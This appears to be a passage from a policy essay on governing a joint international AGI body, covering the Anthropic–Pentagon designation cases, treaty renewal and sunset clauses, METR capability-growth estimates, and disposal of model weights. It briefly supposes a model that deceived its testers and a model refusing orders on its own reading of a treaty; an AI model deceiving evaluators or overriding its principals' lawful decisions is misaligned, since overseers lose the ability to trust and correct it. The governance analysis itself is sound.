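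The government holds that a supplier should not control lawful military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when a company they rely on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges also worried that the model was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling it "a fundamental black box".

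Anthropic argues that the government punished it for disagreeing. In its request for a rehearing, the company said the appeal ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Notice & Comment, a legal blog, noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law instead.

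The courts have disagreed, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. On 27 August the California court, which had called the government's record "slim", set one of them aside. It found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court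 probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The episode suggests that a powerful government may go to considerable trouble to avoid limits that others set. But Anthropic is a private supplier, and the department could look for others. If a joint body had a monopoly, a dissatisfied member would have no other supplier and would have to accept the limits, change them or try to take control of the body.

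Governments may also accept limits in a treaty that they refuse from a company, because they negotiate the terms themselves and the same terms bind the other members. The Pentagon asked for all *lawful* uses, and a ban in a treaty that the United States had ratified could become part of the law. The government would probably still want to decide what the ban covered. The appeal judges' worry about unpredictable AI would apply at least as much to a model that refused orders based on its own interpretation of a treaty.

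### A lapse at the wrong moment

Strict limits could also do harm. One of the main arguments for a joint body is that a monopoly on AGI would give it time to be careful. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be very valuable. Bostrom, who takes no side on whether one project is better than several, argues that a leading developer has less room to stop and test its safeguards when others are close behind.

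Suppose the body's mandate came up for renewal while its researchers had paused work on a model that deceived its testers. If a member with enough votes to block renewal did so, the treaty would lapse, and so would its ban on training large models outside the project. Each member would have data centres on its own soil and engineers who knew the methods, so any government that expected the others to resume the work would have a reason to resume it first.

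*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt instead of building AGI jointly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. They avoid a fixed end date because they think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. The restrictions would instead end when certain conditions were met, which might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse.

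A sunset clause tied to conditions fits the danger better than one tied to a date, but someone has to judge whether the conditions have been met. The United States could prolong the embargo on Iraq because the Security Council had to agree that Iraq had disarmed. A joint AGI body would have a similar advantage, because it would hold most of the evidence about the danger of closing it. At every renewal it could say that this was the wrong time to close, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

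The best answer is probably to put the ban on large training runs in a separate treaty, so that it stays in force when the body's mandate expires. The members could also allow a long period for winding down. Neither step would remove the danger of a sudden gap in controls, since a government that refused to renew the mandate might leave the other treaty too. A ban on particular uses does not create such a gap, but a strict ban on military work could leave the members exposed if a rival outside the treaty built AI weapons.

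### How much could change during one term

METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the length would multiply over a term by 2 raised to the power of (months ÷ 3.6). The table also shows the growth if progress were half as fast. The term in the middle row is the time that Intelsat's members took to agree on their definitive text after the first conference opened.

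| Period | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 doublings, about 10-fold | 1.7 doublings, about 3-fold |
| 27 months | 7.5 doublings, about 180-fold | 3.8 doublings, about 13-fold |
| 5 years | 16.7 doublings, about 100,000-fold | 8.3 doublings, about 320-fold |

The five-year figure in the faster column should not be taken literally. Public models can now complete tasks on METR's harder tests that would take a person up to 27 hours, so a 100,000-fold increase would mean completing tasks that take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work. The tests are also mostly software tasks, and being able to do longer ones does not translate directly into more economic or military power. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress, while AI doing more of the research could speed it up.

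The calculation still shows that a term set in years does little to limit how much the technology changes before the term ends. Forethought's draft allows up to five years after AGI before definitive arrangements, and even at half the current pace of progress, the technology would be very different by then. One-year terms would keep up better, but they would also give every member with a blocking vote a chance to demand concessions each year.

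A charter could instead tie decisions to what the AI can do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a report about a purely American project, recommends that technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Developers would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage, and a board of technical experts could refuse to let them proceed. In a joint body, this would work like a renewal vote held more often when progress was faster. However, it would depend on honest tests and on people who could decide quickly. Bostrom warns that in a very fast takeoff no ordinary regulatory process could keep up, so much would depend on the judgment of whoever held the key positions.

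### Who keeps the model when the body closes?

Dissolving the body would raise a problem that the League of Nations did not have with its buildings, because many people can hold copies of a model file at once. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

| What members could do with the weights | Main advantage | Main problem |
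|---|---|---|
| Destroy them | Ends the danger from that model if no copy survives | Members lose a very valuable asset and cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy |
| Give every member a copy | No member has to go without | Joint control ends permanently, and members with the most computing power gain the most |
| Hand them to a successor | Can keep the keys, switches and other safeguards in place | Members must agree on a successor while they are in dispute |

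Under the Forethought draft, the organization owns the models, and releasing the weights requires two-thirds of the votes. The draft does not specify who would get the weights if the organization closed. Without an agreement, each government would be left with whatever was running on its territory, which would favour the United States. Members that feared this might keep voting to extend a body they no longer wanted.

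Destruction of the model would be hard to verify. Inspectors could watch technicians erase every copy on an official list, but they could not prove that the list was complete. It would help to split the weights among nine founders from the start, with one part each and six parts needed to unlock the stored model. Any four founders could then make it unrecoverable by destroying their parts, without having to trust the other five. Splitting the weights would not disable a working copy that somebody had already unlocked, or prevent members from training a similar model.

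It might be easier to check whether anyone was using a forbidden model than whether anyone still had it. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how they are used. Their plan focuses on preventing the training of dangerous models, but they acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments would also have to control who runs it, which requires more intrusive inspection. Inspection can detect secret violations, but if a government openly kept its copy and ran it, the others would have to resort to sanctions or force.
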